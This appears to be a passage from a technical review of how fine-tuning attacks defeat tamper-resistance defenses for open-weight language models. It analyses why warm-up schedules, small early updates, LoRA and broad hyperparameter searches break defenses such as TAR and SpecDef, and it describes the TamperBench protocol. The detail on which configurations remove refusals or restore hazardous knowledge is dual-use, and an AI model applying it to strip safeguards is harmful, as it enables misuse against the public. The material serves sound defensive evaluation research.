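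Large gradients also affect later steps, because AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients and divides each update by its square root. Suppose the first gradient for a weight is 100 times as large as each later one, and the later ones are identical. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the weight moves at only 10 percent of its normal speed at step 100, 25 percent at step 500 and 38 percent at step 1,000. An early explosion could therefore damage the model and then slow its recovery for most of the attack.

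This slowdown might help explain a result that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for TAR. During a 1,000-step attack, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum uncertainty for about 200 steps, and the loss then settled at a high level. They took this as clear evidence that the defense was working as designed, since TAR trains for this uncertainty. But if AdamW was also making very small updates by then, part of the plateau would come from the optimizer, and a different schedule could remove it.

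The program computes the first gradient on the released weights, before any update, so the schedule can't affect it. If a longer warm-up prevents the later explosion, then the first updates at least partly cause the explosion and don't just result from it.

Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit such as 1.0, could help test these ideas. It hardly changes AdamW's first update, because the division cancels the shrinkage, but it stops a huge gradient from dominating the running average. If clipping alone made the original attack reliable, the slowdown would be the more likely explanation, whereas overshooting would be more likely if clipping made no difference. The Hugging Face trainer clips at 1.0 by default, which may be one reason that Qi and colleagues' attacks were more stable with that trainer.

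### Was it the warm-up or the decay?

Qi and colleagues changed the warm-up and the decay together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed. In one passage they credit "warmup or learning rate decay" with stabilizing the first steps, but the decay in their new schedule began only after step 100, so it can't have prevented an explosion in the first few steps. The decay could have helped later, since smaller updates near the end of a run let the weights settle.

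Two more attacks would separate the effects of warm-up and decay. One would use 100 warm-up steps and then a constant rate, and the other 30 warm-up steps and then cosine decay. If the first succeeded reliably and the second stayed erratic, the warm-up would explain the result. The opposite outcome would point to the decay. Five seeds for each attack would mean ten runs of at most 16.4 million tokens. Judging by the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' much longer attack, each run should cost only a few dollars.

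The conference version of the TAR paper already provides some of the evidence, because it reports a separate score for each attack. The table shows the results for 500-step attacks that used full fine-tuning on the same hazardous texts with a batch size of 64. Each score is the percentage on WMDP-Bio, averaged over three seeds. LLMU is an unlearning method that raises the model's loss on hazardous text. Like RMU, it doesn't train against simulated attacks.

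| Optimizer and schedule | Learning rate | TAR | LLMU | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, constant | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 | 63 | 65 |
| AdamW, 30 warm-up steps | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 | 63 | 62 |
| AdamW, SGDR | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| AdamW, constant | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| AdamW, 30 warm-up steps | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 61 | 65 | 67 |
| Schedule-free AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 25 | 64 | 68 |
| Adadelta | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 43 | 58 | 58 |
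| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 24 | 27 | 70 |

The SGDR schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, jumps back to the peak and repeats. It normally starts at the peak with no warm-up, yet it more than doubled the score on TAR, while 30 steps of warm-up made no difference. This suggests that decay can weaken TAR without warm-up. However, SGDR may not be reliable, because its average of 53 percent could come from two runs near 67 percent and one that failed completely. The paper's list of attacks also omits how often the rate jumped back, which determines how quickly it fell at the start.

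The run with the low learning rate is stronger evidence that smaller early updates help the attacker. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ with no warm-up, the rates over the first 30 steps add up to 6 × 10⁻⁵, even less than with the 100-step warm-up, and the attack raised the score on TAR to 60 percent. But the rate also stayed low for the rest of the run, so we can't tell from this result whether the smaller updates helped early in the run or later.

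Tamirisa and colleagues explain the failures differently, saying that some learning-rate attacks fell outside the range that TAR's training simulates. The simulated attacks had no warm-up, and their learning rates added up to at least 1.28 × 10⁻³ over 64 steps. Over the first 64 steps of the 100-step warm-up, the learning rates added up to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. A gentler attack would therefore produce intermediate versions of the model that TAR's training never covered. This is compatible with Qi and colleagues' account, because training against abrupt attacks may have favored weights that make an abrupt start unstable.

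Not every model that TAR protects has this weakness. The chemistry version scored 27 percent after an attack at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 25 percent after SGDR at 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 47.8 percent for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues could test only the biology version because it was the only one the developers had released.

Attacks on TAR don't always work better at low learning rates. In the biology tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, TAR resisted the attack at the lowest rate and failed at the higher ones. These attacks also differed in other ways from those where low rates worked better, and it is unclear which difference reversed the pattern.

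The conference version of the TAR paper cites Qi and colleagues and responds to their findings about data order and prompt format, but it doesn't test their schedule, which had already proved most reliable with full fine-tuning. None of its 26 biology attacks has more than 30 warm-up steps, so its claim of resistance to hundreds of steps doesn't cover that schedule.

### Other optimizers

The last row of the table shows why comparing optimizers at the same learning rate is misleading. SGD was probably too weak at this rate to test TAR's resistance. It left TAR at 24 percent, but it also left LLMU at 27 percent, which AdamW raised to 63 percent. If the gradient has a norm of 1, a plain SGD step at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is about 90,000 times shorter than AdamW's first step. Nesterov momentum lengthens later steps by accumulating past gradients, but it can make up only a small part of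 that difference.

SGD still raised RMU to 70 percent, so some defenses fail after very small changes to the weights. The test can identify very fragile defenses, but it can't show that TAR resists SGD at learning rates suited to SGD. Tamirisa and colleagues tried only one other rate, 4 × 10⁻⁵, with nearly the same result.

Adadelta, like AdamW, adjusts the update size for each weight, but with the usual constants it starts with much smaller steps. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, its first update moves a weight by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, about 300 times less than AdamW's. It raised the score on TAR to 43 percent, which fits the pattern of gentler attacks doing better.

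A fairer comparison searches for good settings for each optimizer. In *TamperBench*, a framework for testing how well open-weight models resist tampering, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. They first ran 70 trials with AdamW, using a program that chose new settings based on earlier results. In another 70 trials, the program could also choose SGD or AdaFactor, an optimizer that saves memory by storing summaries of the squared gradients instead of one average per weight.

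The wider search found no stronger attack. Its best trials still used AdamW and reached about the same harmfulness, roughly 0.63 on the StrongREJECT scale, with a similar loss of general ability. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 made more difference, raising the best scores to around 0.7. Hossain and colleagues conclude that AdamW is a reasonable default and use it throughout their main tests.

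That conclusion is sensible for saving computing power, but it comes from one model with no special defense. An optimizer with no advantage there might still work better than AdamW against a defense that makes AdamW unstable. The search may also have favored AdamW, because a program that learns from earlier trials soon stops trying an optimizer that starts badly, and SGD usually needs much higher learning rates. The main tests search rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If the optimizer comparison used a similar range, its learning rates may have been too low to test SGD fairly.

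Hossain and colleagues' main tests vary the learning rate schedule between constant and cosine decay, but don't include warm-up. The search can still keep the first updates small by using a low learning rate, which worked against TAR's biology model. It can't combine small first updates with a high peak rate, the approach Qi and colleagues used.

There is very little evidence on how the choice of optimizer affects defended models. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which compares a new defense with RepNoise and Booster, lists only AdamW for its fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, gradient clipping at 1.0 and warm-up over 20 percent of the steps. These settings should make training fairly stable, but with only one setup, we can't tell whether the defenses would rank differently under another.

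*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PATCHER, tested another optimizer, Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole and adjusts the update so that it is about equally strong in every direction. When the attack used Muon, the model defended with Booster answered an average of only 1.9 percent of harmful requests across three test sets. In one of the study's learning-rate tests, a model with the same defense answered 82.4 percent. The learning rate may have been too low or too high for Muon, so the 1.9 percent result does not show that Booster resists attacks that use it.

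The choice of optimizer may also depend on how the developer originally trained the model. *DETER* (2026) introduces a defense that suppresses a subject during pretraining, when a model first learns from general text, and tests it on medicine. The attacker fine-tunes on medical papers for up to 100 steps, and *DETER* measures how much text the model needs to reach a target level on unseen ones. The attacker gets the learning rate that works fastest for each model and seed, which avoids the problem with the SGD tests on TAR.

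Attacks on models pretrained with Muon were slower with AdamW than with Muon. *DETER* cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning is generally less effective when its optimizer differs from the one used in pretraining. Attacks with AdamW were fastest with three warm-up steps, while those with Muon were fastest with none. The 100-step warm-up that worked well against TAR would have taken up this entire attack. The AdamW results come from only one seed, compared with three for Muon, so the size of the difference in speed is uncertain. If the difference holds up, testing a Muon-pretrained model only with AdamW would make its defense look stronger than it is.

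## LoRA and full fine-tuning: why resistance to one need not carry over to the other

A defense that resists full fine-tuning can fail against LoRA, even with the same data, learning rate, optimizer and number of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues reported such a failure in their own tests of TAR.

Evaluators need to include LoRA because it lets people with modest hardware fine-tune large models. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, so full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 64 gigabytes of memory for the averages alone, at four bytes per number. A rank-16 adapter covering all the main weight matrices of Llama-3-8B has only about 42 million weights, and their averages take up about a third of a gigabyte.

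### What a low-rank update can change

Suppose a weight matrix takes an input x of 4,096 numbers. A rank-16 adapter multiplies x by A, which compresses it to 16 numbers, and then by B, which expands those 16 numbers to the size of the output. The adapter adds this to what the frozen matrix produces:

(α/r)B(Ax)

At any point in training, the adapter responds to only 16 independent directions in the input and can change the output in only 16. These directions can shift as training proceeds, but their number can't increase. Full fine-tuning can use all 4,096.

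*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on how much this restriction matters. Biderman and colleagues found that the weight changes made by full fine-tuning have a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter. When they trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap when the model was learning to follow instructions, but not when it was learning from large amounts of new text. A small adapter may therefore be worse at teaching a model new material than at changing how it uses what it already knows, which is all that removing refusals requires.

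LoRA's performance also depends on which weight matrices get adapters. According to the same review, Dettmers and colleagues found that adapters on two of the attention matrices fell short of full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. A LoRA attack can therefore fail because it covers too few matrices, which would make a defense look stronger than it is. Tamirisa and colleagues avoided this problem by adapting seven matrices in every layer, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block.

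### Why the same learning rate means different things

B starts at zero, and programs usually give A random starting values between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of columns in the original matrix W. On the first step, AdamW moves each number in B by about the learning rate, η. It doesn't move A, whose gradient is zero as long as B is zero. The typical change in one entry of W is then

η × (α/r) × √(r / 3k)

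The square root is the typical size of a sum of r random numbers from A. With a rank of 16, an α of 32 and 4,096 columns, the entry changes by about 0.07η. Full fine-tuning would change it by η, about 14 times as much.

The table shows how this first change depends on the rank when α stays at 32 and W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The last column uses the scaling factor α/√r, which Kalajdzievski proposed because the usual factor weakens training at high ranks.

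| Rank | Numbers trained | First change, α/r scaling | First change, α/√r scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.14η | 0.29η |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.07η | 0.29η |
| 64 | 524,288 | 0.04η | 0.29η |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 0.02η | 0.29η |

Under the usual scaling, raising the rank from 16 to 256 while holding α fixed gives the adapter more directions to work with but makes the first change to the weights a quarter as large, so the attack might get weaker. If α rises in proportion to the rank, the first change grows instead. Readers can therefore infer little about a LoRA attack's strength from its learning rate unless the paper also gives the rank, α and the scaling rule.

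LoRA changes W less than full fine-tuning does at first, but the gap shrinks during training because LoRA's change to W is the product of two matrices that are both changing. At a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the entries of A can move by up to 0.02 in 1,000 steps, which is more than their largest starting value of about 0.016. By then, the largest possible change to an entry of W is about the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning. LoRA's changes to W therefore start slowly and speed up, a little like those in a run with a warm-up, even though the learning rate is constant.

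Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and many people use this as a rule of thumb. Hayou and colleagues found that LoRA's two matrices, A and B, also train best at different learning rates, although most programs use the same rate for both.

### TAR under LoRA

Qi and colleagues reran two of the original attacks on TAR's biology model, one using full fine-tuning and the other LoRA. The attacks were otherwise identical, each running for 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the original tests, full fine-tuning had only partly recovered the removed knowledge, with a WMDP-Bio score of about 45 percent, while LoRA had largely broken the defense. They reproduced the LoRA result with both the original code and their own.

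Qi and colleagues estimate that LoRA also used less compute, at 7.1 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations compared with 8.9 × 10¹⁷ for full fine-tuning, a saving of about 20 percent. The usual approximation gives a saving of one-third, but their profiling tool doesn't count every operation.

The gap between the two attacks is partly due to chance, since the best rerun with full fine-tuning exceeded 60 percent. Full fine-tuning could therefore also defeat TAR at these settings, but not reliably.

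Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to parameter-efficient fine-tuning varies. Qi and colleagues object that the paper doesn't emphasize this weakness in its security claims, and that the weakness is a security failure if attackers can use LoRA. LoRA has little effect on TAR's reported average because only two of the attacks used it. All five attacks in the evaluation of TAR's refusal version used full fine-tuning, so that version's reported advantage over other defenses may not extend to LoRA.

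Nobody has established why LoRA worked better against TAR. There are at least three plausible explanations, all untested.

TAR may be vulnerable to LoRA attacks because every simulated attack in its training used full fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues attribute the weakness to this narrow range of attacks. They had already fixed a similar weakness by adding the successful attacks to the simulation. Adding LoRA attacks in the same way would test the explanation, but their paper lists no such version. Even if that worked, an adapter with a different rank or applied to different layers might still succeed.

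Another possibility is that LoRA succeeded because its first updates were small. TAR seems to make training unstable at the start, and gentler schedules avoid this. Over the first 30 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, full fine-tuning can change an entry of W by up to 6 × 10⁻⁴. LoRA with TAR's settings would typically change it by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the maximum change under full fine-tuning with the 100-step warm-up that made Qi and colleagues' attack reliable. Full fine-tuning at a tenth of the learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶, also raised TAR's score to 60 percent, and its first updates are about as small as LoRA's at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

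The third explanation is that LoRA does less damage to the model. Tamirisa and colleagues observed that when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model usually loses much of its general ability. An adapter can change each matrix in only 16 directions, so it may have fewer ways to cause this damage. However, Alderete and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Shuttleworth and colleagues. In six classification tasks, LoRA added new directions to the weights that were nearly at right angles to the existing ones, and these caused the model to forget things.

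The small-update explanation has more indirect support than the others, because it also accounts for the results with warm-up and low learning rates. Evaluators could test it by comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning with first updates of the same size. If LoRA lost its advantage, update size would explain most of the gap. If LoRA still did better, the cause would more likely be its restricted update directions or the lack of LoRA in TAR's training.

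### SpecDef under LoRA

SpecDef, which makes training unstable by enlarging some of the model's singular values by a chosen multiplier, resisted LoRA once the multiplier was big enough. Rosati and colleagues tested it on gpt-oss-20b with five layers altered. Each cell in the table gives the average number of steps until the run either passed a score of 60 percent on the harmful task or diverged, followed by the average final score.

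| Learning rate | No SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67%; some diverged | 10 steps, 26%; all diverged |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 236 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 57%; some diverged | 10 steps, 0%; all diverged |
| 10⁻³ | 193 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 26%; all diverged | 10 steps, 0%; all diverged |

With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, SpecDef helped the attacker. The average run ended after 16 steps instead of 580 and had a higher score. The same thing happened with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B, because SpecDef magnifies the effect of every update.

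Freezing the original weights doesn't prevent the magnification. If a model multiplies its input by 1,000 and then by 0.001, any small number LoRA adds to the frozen 0.001 is still multiplied by 1,000 in the output. The instability comes from training one part of an altered pair without a matching change in the other. SpecDef's effect on LoRA could therefore depend on which layers the developer alters and which layers the adapters cover, so an evaluation needs to report both.

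Rosati and colleagues conclude that 10,000 is the smallest multiplier that works when SpecDef alters several layers, but they tested only two multipliers and three learning rates in this experiment. The true threshold at these rates could therefore be anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000, and it could be higher at lower rates. In the full fine-tuning tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a multiplier of 10,000 stopped attacks at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ but often failed at 10⁻⁶. The LoRA tests on gpt-oss-20b included no learning rate below 10⁻⁴. Training at that rate was already slow for the undefended model, but SpecDef speeds up training so much that lower rates might become useful to an attacker.

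Divergence also doesn't guarantee that the model is harmless. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the average score was 26 percent, with a standard deviation of 27 points. With three seeds, the number the paper gives, at least one run must have scored above 50 percent. A run counts as diverged once its perplexity has doubled, and a model can still write readable text at that point.

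SpecDef also blocked LoRA on Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Rosati and colleagues started from a version in which an earlier method, ESD, had reduced nudity. A detector found 346 instances of nudity in a set of 205 images before ESD and 59 after it. After LoRA training, the count was 311 with no added defense, 128 with the IMMA defense, and zero with SpecDef. However, the model with SpecDef may also have lost the ability to produce good images of other things, because Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defense.

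### Tuning both methods

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly disappears in tests of refusals when each method's settings are tuned separately. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10 percent. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

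An attacker who lacks the resources for full fine-tuning therefore loses very little by using LoRA, at least on average. LoRA also worked on larger models. With 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, it reached 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

The two averages don't show that a defense will resist both methods equally. Most of the 21 models had no special defense, and opposite differences on individual models could cancel out. *TamperBench* also measures refusals, whereas the LoRA result for TAR concerns hazardous knowledge. The averages also depend on the limit on how much ability a model could lose. When Hossain and colleagues removed that limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent.

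The experiment by Alderete and colleagues shows more directly how tuning can change a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, though it didn't study attacks. They trained small models on 29,095 labeled prompts to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their main comparison used a 400-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They trained it 15 times with LoRA and 15 times with full fine-tuning, changing the seed each time.

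Before running any experiments, they decided that a difference of up to two percentage points in accuracy would be too small to matter. They would call the methods equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within two points of zero, and the result inconclusive if the interval crossed that limit. They began with conventional learning rates, ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Later they searched six rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the comparison using the best rate for each.

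| | Conventional rates | Tuned rates |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Full fine-tuning learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| LoRA accuracy | 82.57% | 84.45% |
| Full fine-tuning accuracy | 84.63% | 84.07% |
| Lead of full fine-tuning | 2.06 points | −0.37 points |
| 90% confidence interval | 1.17 to 2.95 | −0.75 to 0.00 |
| Verdict | Inconclusive | Equivalent |

At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning looked clearly better than LoRA, though the size of its lead was uncertain. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few low-scoring seeds can't explain the gap. But the lead disappeared when both methods used a quarter of those rates, mostly because LoRA gained 1.88 points, while full fine-tuning lost 0.56.

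LoRA was much more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a learning rate that was too high. On the validation data, LoRA's accuracy was above 86 percent at the lower rates, 83.6 percent at the conventional rate and 68.0 percent at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2 percent at five times its conventional rate. Tuning the learning rate also cut LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points. An evaluator who runs LoRA at slightly too high a rate could therefore mistake a badly tuned attack for a strong defense, or see large differences between seeds that a lower rate would remove.

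The best learning rate for LoRA was again ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but nearly equal rates would have worked almost as well. LoRA at 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵ each came close to their results at their own best rates. The adapter's settings may explain this. Alderete and colleagues used a rank of 16 and an α of 64 with the α/√r rule, which gives a scaling factor of 16, eight times the factor in the attacks on TAR. Their weight matrices were also smaller. With the usual starting values, LoRA's first change to a weight would be slightly larger than that of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate, rather than 14 times smaller as in the attacks on TAR.

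Alderete and colleagues searched for better learning rates only on the encoder. They also trained a decoder, the type of model that generates text and the usual target of harmful fine-tuning. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning the decoder beat LoRA by 2.75 points when the model chose a label and by 2.65 when it wrote one, but both results were inconclusive. When they trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after the label, LoRA gained 4 points and matched full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The gap between the two methods can therefore depend on the training text as well as the learning rate, and harmful fine-tuning usually trains on full answers rather than single labels.

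## Searching over configurations: grids, guided search and the utility limit

An attack may work only when several settings are right at once, so an evaluator who changes one setting at a time can miss it. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the warm-up, the number of steps and the scaling of any adapter. Evaluators can address this with a sweep, which runs the attack under many configurations. There are several ways to choose those configurations, and each can miss strong attacks.

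### Ways to choose configurations

Grid search takes a short list of values for each setting and runs every combination. Five values for each of six settings make 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, so grids are practical only for a few settings. A grid also can't test values between those listed. Against PATCHER, a grid of only 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ would have missed the most harmful learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Random search draws each configuration at random from ranges that the evaluator sets. For the same number of runs, it tests more values of each setting than a grid does, which helps when only one or two settings matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 runs over six settings, where a grid can test only about two values per setting and random search tests 60. If the result depends almost entirely on the learning rate, the grid has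 in effect tested only two attacks. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) points out that random search is also easier to extend, because the evaluator can draw more configurations.

Random draws can leave some combinations of settings untested, however. If an evaluator divides each of two settings into a low half and a high half, four random draws will cover all four combinations only 9 percent of the time. With three settings, eight draws will cover all eight combinations about once in 400 attempts. (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the 9 percent figure for three settings, but its formula produces that number for two.) Some methods spread the draws more evenly, though it's unclear how much this helps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites experiments in which such methods consistently beat plain random search, while *Hyperparameter Optimization*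 reports no significant advantage.

Guided search, or Bayesian optimization, uses the results so far to choose what to try next. One common version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts finished trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates which settings are typical of each group, then tries a configuration that is much more typical of the good group than of the rest. This saves many runs when good configurations lie close together.

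The weakness of guided search is that it depends on its early trials. Optuna, a widely used search program, by default draws its first ten configurations at random. If the strongest attacks occupy 5 percent of the search space, all ten will miss that region 60 percent of the time. The program then has to find the region with no results from it, and may settle on a weaker attack elsewhere.

Some programs also stop unpromising runs early to save computing power, which is risky with defenses that delay an attack. TAR kept the attacker's loss high for about 500 steps before results began to vary, so a program that stopped unpromising runs after 100 steps could have discarded the attacks that later succeeded.

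### How many trials are enough?

The formula for repeated runs with different seeds, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that random search finds at least one strong attack, where p is the share of the search space that contains strong attacks and n is the number of trials. Forty trials have an 87 percent chance of hitting the best 5 percent of the space at least once, and 59 trials have a 95 percent chance.

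| Trials | Best 10% of the space | Best 5% | Best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 99% | 87% | 33% |
| 59 | Over 99% | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 99% | 63% |

The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, but it usually affects p. Suppose an attack needs a learning rate within a certain twofold range, one of the two longest of six step counts, and one specific prompt format out of three. If the search covers learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ on a logarithmic scale, the twofold range makes up 10 percent of it. The share of suitable configurations is then 0.10 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 1.1 percent. Forty random trials would have only a 36 percent chance of finding one, and raising that chance to 95 percent would take 268 trials.

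Finding a configuration in the best 5 percent doesn't guarantee a result close to the maximum, because if harmfulness has a narrow peak, most of that 5 percent may lie well below it. Random variation between runs also makes the search harder. If a strong configuration works with only half of all seeds and the evaluator runs each configuration once, 40 trials have a 64 percent chance of at least one success instead of 87 percent.

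### TamperBench's protocol

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls for standardized tests of many attack and defense configurations. It also notes that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. *TamperBench* is the most systematic attempt at standardized testing so far. In the KDD 2026 conference version, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks.

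Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data. One uses full fine-tuning, one uses LoRA, one trains on a French translation of the data, and three use forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds a fixed phrase or framing to the harmful examples. Two more attacks train on harmless text from books, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

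For each model and fine-tuning attack, the protocol works as follows:

1. Optuna chooses a configuration, and the program fine-tunes the model on 1,350 examples.
2. The program measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro.
3. Optuna uses the harmfulness score to choose the next configuration, for a total of 40 trials.
4. The evaluators discard every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10 percent of its value before the attack.
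5. They report the most harmful of the remaining trials.

The search covers these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, on a logarithmic scale |
| Steps | 16, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| Schedule | Constant or cosine decay |
| Prompt format | Three options |
| LoRA rank | 8, 16, 32 or 64, with α at twice the rank |

The batch size is 16 per processor. On one processor, the longest run therefore goes through the 1,350 examples about 12 times. (The paper also lists a single epoch, but in the Hugging Face trainer a step limit overrides the number of epochs.)

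Excluding learning rate, a grid over the same space has 36 combinations for full fine-tuning and 144 for LoRA. With seven learning rates, it would take 252 and 1,008 runs respectively for each model, compared with 40 for the guided search. The guided search still requires 6,720 runs to cover eight attacks on 21 models with 40 trials each. Hossain and colleagues tested the ninth attack, on the prompt's internal representation, in only one configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much compute.

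Evaluators could learn more from each run by testing the model during training, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do every 100 steps. At a constant learning rate, a 1,024-step run includes every shorter run, so one run could replace six. This doesn't work with cosine decay, because the learning rate at each step depends on the planned length of the run.

### Why an attack needs a utility limit

A search that optimizes only for harmfulness can select a broken model, like the fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent. Guessing among the ten options would score about 10 percent. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is, so a model that writes specific, convincing but wrong instructions would score high for harmfulness while giving an attacker little help.

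The 10 percent limit is relative to a model's original accuracy. An attacked Qwen3-8B can lose 5.9 percentage points, which leaves it at 53 percent, while a less accurate model can lose fewer. The choice of 10 percent is a judgment about how much loss attackers would accept. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20 percent, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, so some of the resistance these models showed under the stricter limit came from the limit. The paper reports results under several limits, so readers can apply their own.

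The protocol applies the limit only after the search has finished. Optuna therefore runs without any information about whether a configuration ruined the model, and it may keep trying nearby settings because their harmfulness scores are high. If half of the 40 trials break the limit, only 20 remain. Twenty random trials would have a 64 percent chance of including one from the best 5 percent. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* describes constrained search as a way to meet practical requirements while optimizing something else. Using it here would direct Optuna toward attacks that leave the model both harmful and capable, and it might find worse outcomes than *TamperBench* reports.

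Measurement error also matters near the limit. For a model that answers 44 percent of the questions correctly, the limit allows a loss of 4.4 points. The standard error of a score based on 560 questions is about 2.1 points, so some runs near the limit will be misclassified by chance. An earlier version of *TamperBench* used only 140 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points, nearly the whole permitted loss. The error in the measured loss is probably smaller than these figures if the model answers the same questions before and after the attack.

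MMLU-Pro may also miss the loss of abilities that it doesn't test. Hossain and colleagues checked this using 48 combinations of model and attack. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10 percent, scores on four other tests, covering instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding, also fell by at least 10 percent 79 to 89 percent of the time. This supports using MMLU-Pro to reject damaged models, but it doesn't show that a model within the limit has kept its other abilities, because the comparison only includes cases where MMLU-Pro dropped.

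### What the sweeps found

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, even with the utility limit. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most severe attack. Smaller models tended to score lower, mostly because their answers were lower in quality. After malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, though the two refused about equally often.

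The five defended models were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hossain and colleagues used the weights released by each defense's developers, so the results can't be due to a faulty copy of the defense. TAR did best, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 across the malicious attacks by one of the paper's two scoring methods, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. After these attacks, it also refused 38 percent of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10 percent.

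TAR had lost much of its general ability before anyone attacked it. It scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with at least 40 percent for the other defended models. Part of the gap came from formatting, because TAR gave no answer letter in 22 percent of its responses. But a more flexible grader raised its score only to 24 percent, so most of the gap came from lost ability.

This loss lowers the utility limit for TAR, because the limit is set relative to each model's score before the attack. An attacked TAR model needs only about 16 percent on MMLU-Pro to count as a success, while an attacked version of the undefended model needs about 40 percent. Even at the same harmfulness score, the attacked TAR model would be much less useful to an attacker who wants a capable model. Evaluators could avoid this by setting one minimum for both, based on the undefended model. The attacker would then have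 to repair TAR's general ability as well as remove its refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defenses and applied them to models. After the attack sweeps, most of these models were about as harmful as the undefended baseline. Two of the defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, also lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters from about 40 to 8 percent. CTRL rewrites training data to make safe answers more predictable, but the rewriting may not have caused the drop, because ordinary training on the same data without it lowered scores by a similar amount.

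### How faithful are the re-implementations?

A defense can fail a test because the evaluator implemented it badly, so Hossain and colleagues checked each of their seven implementations, with mixed results. Besides CTRL, the defenses include CRL, which groups the model's activations on harmful prompts together, and RSN-Tune, which retrains neurons that respond to harmful requests. T-Vaccine applies Vaccine's perturbations only to the layers most relevant to safety.

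| Defense | Relation to the original | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Follows the published algorithm | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | No change listed | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% |
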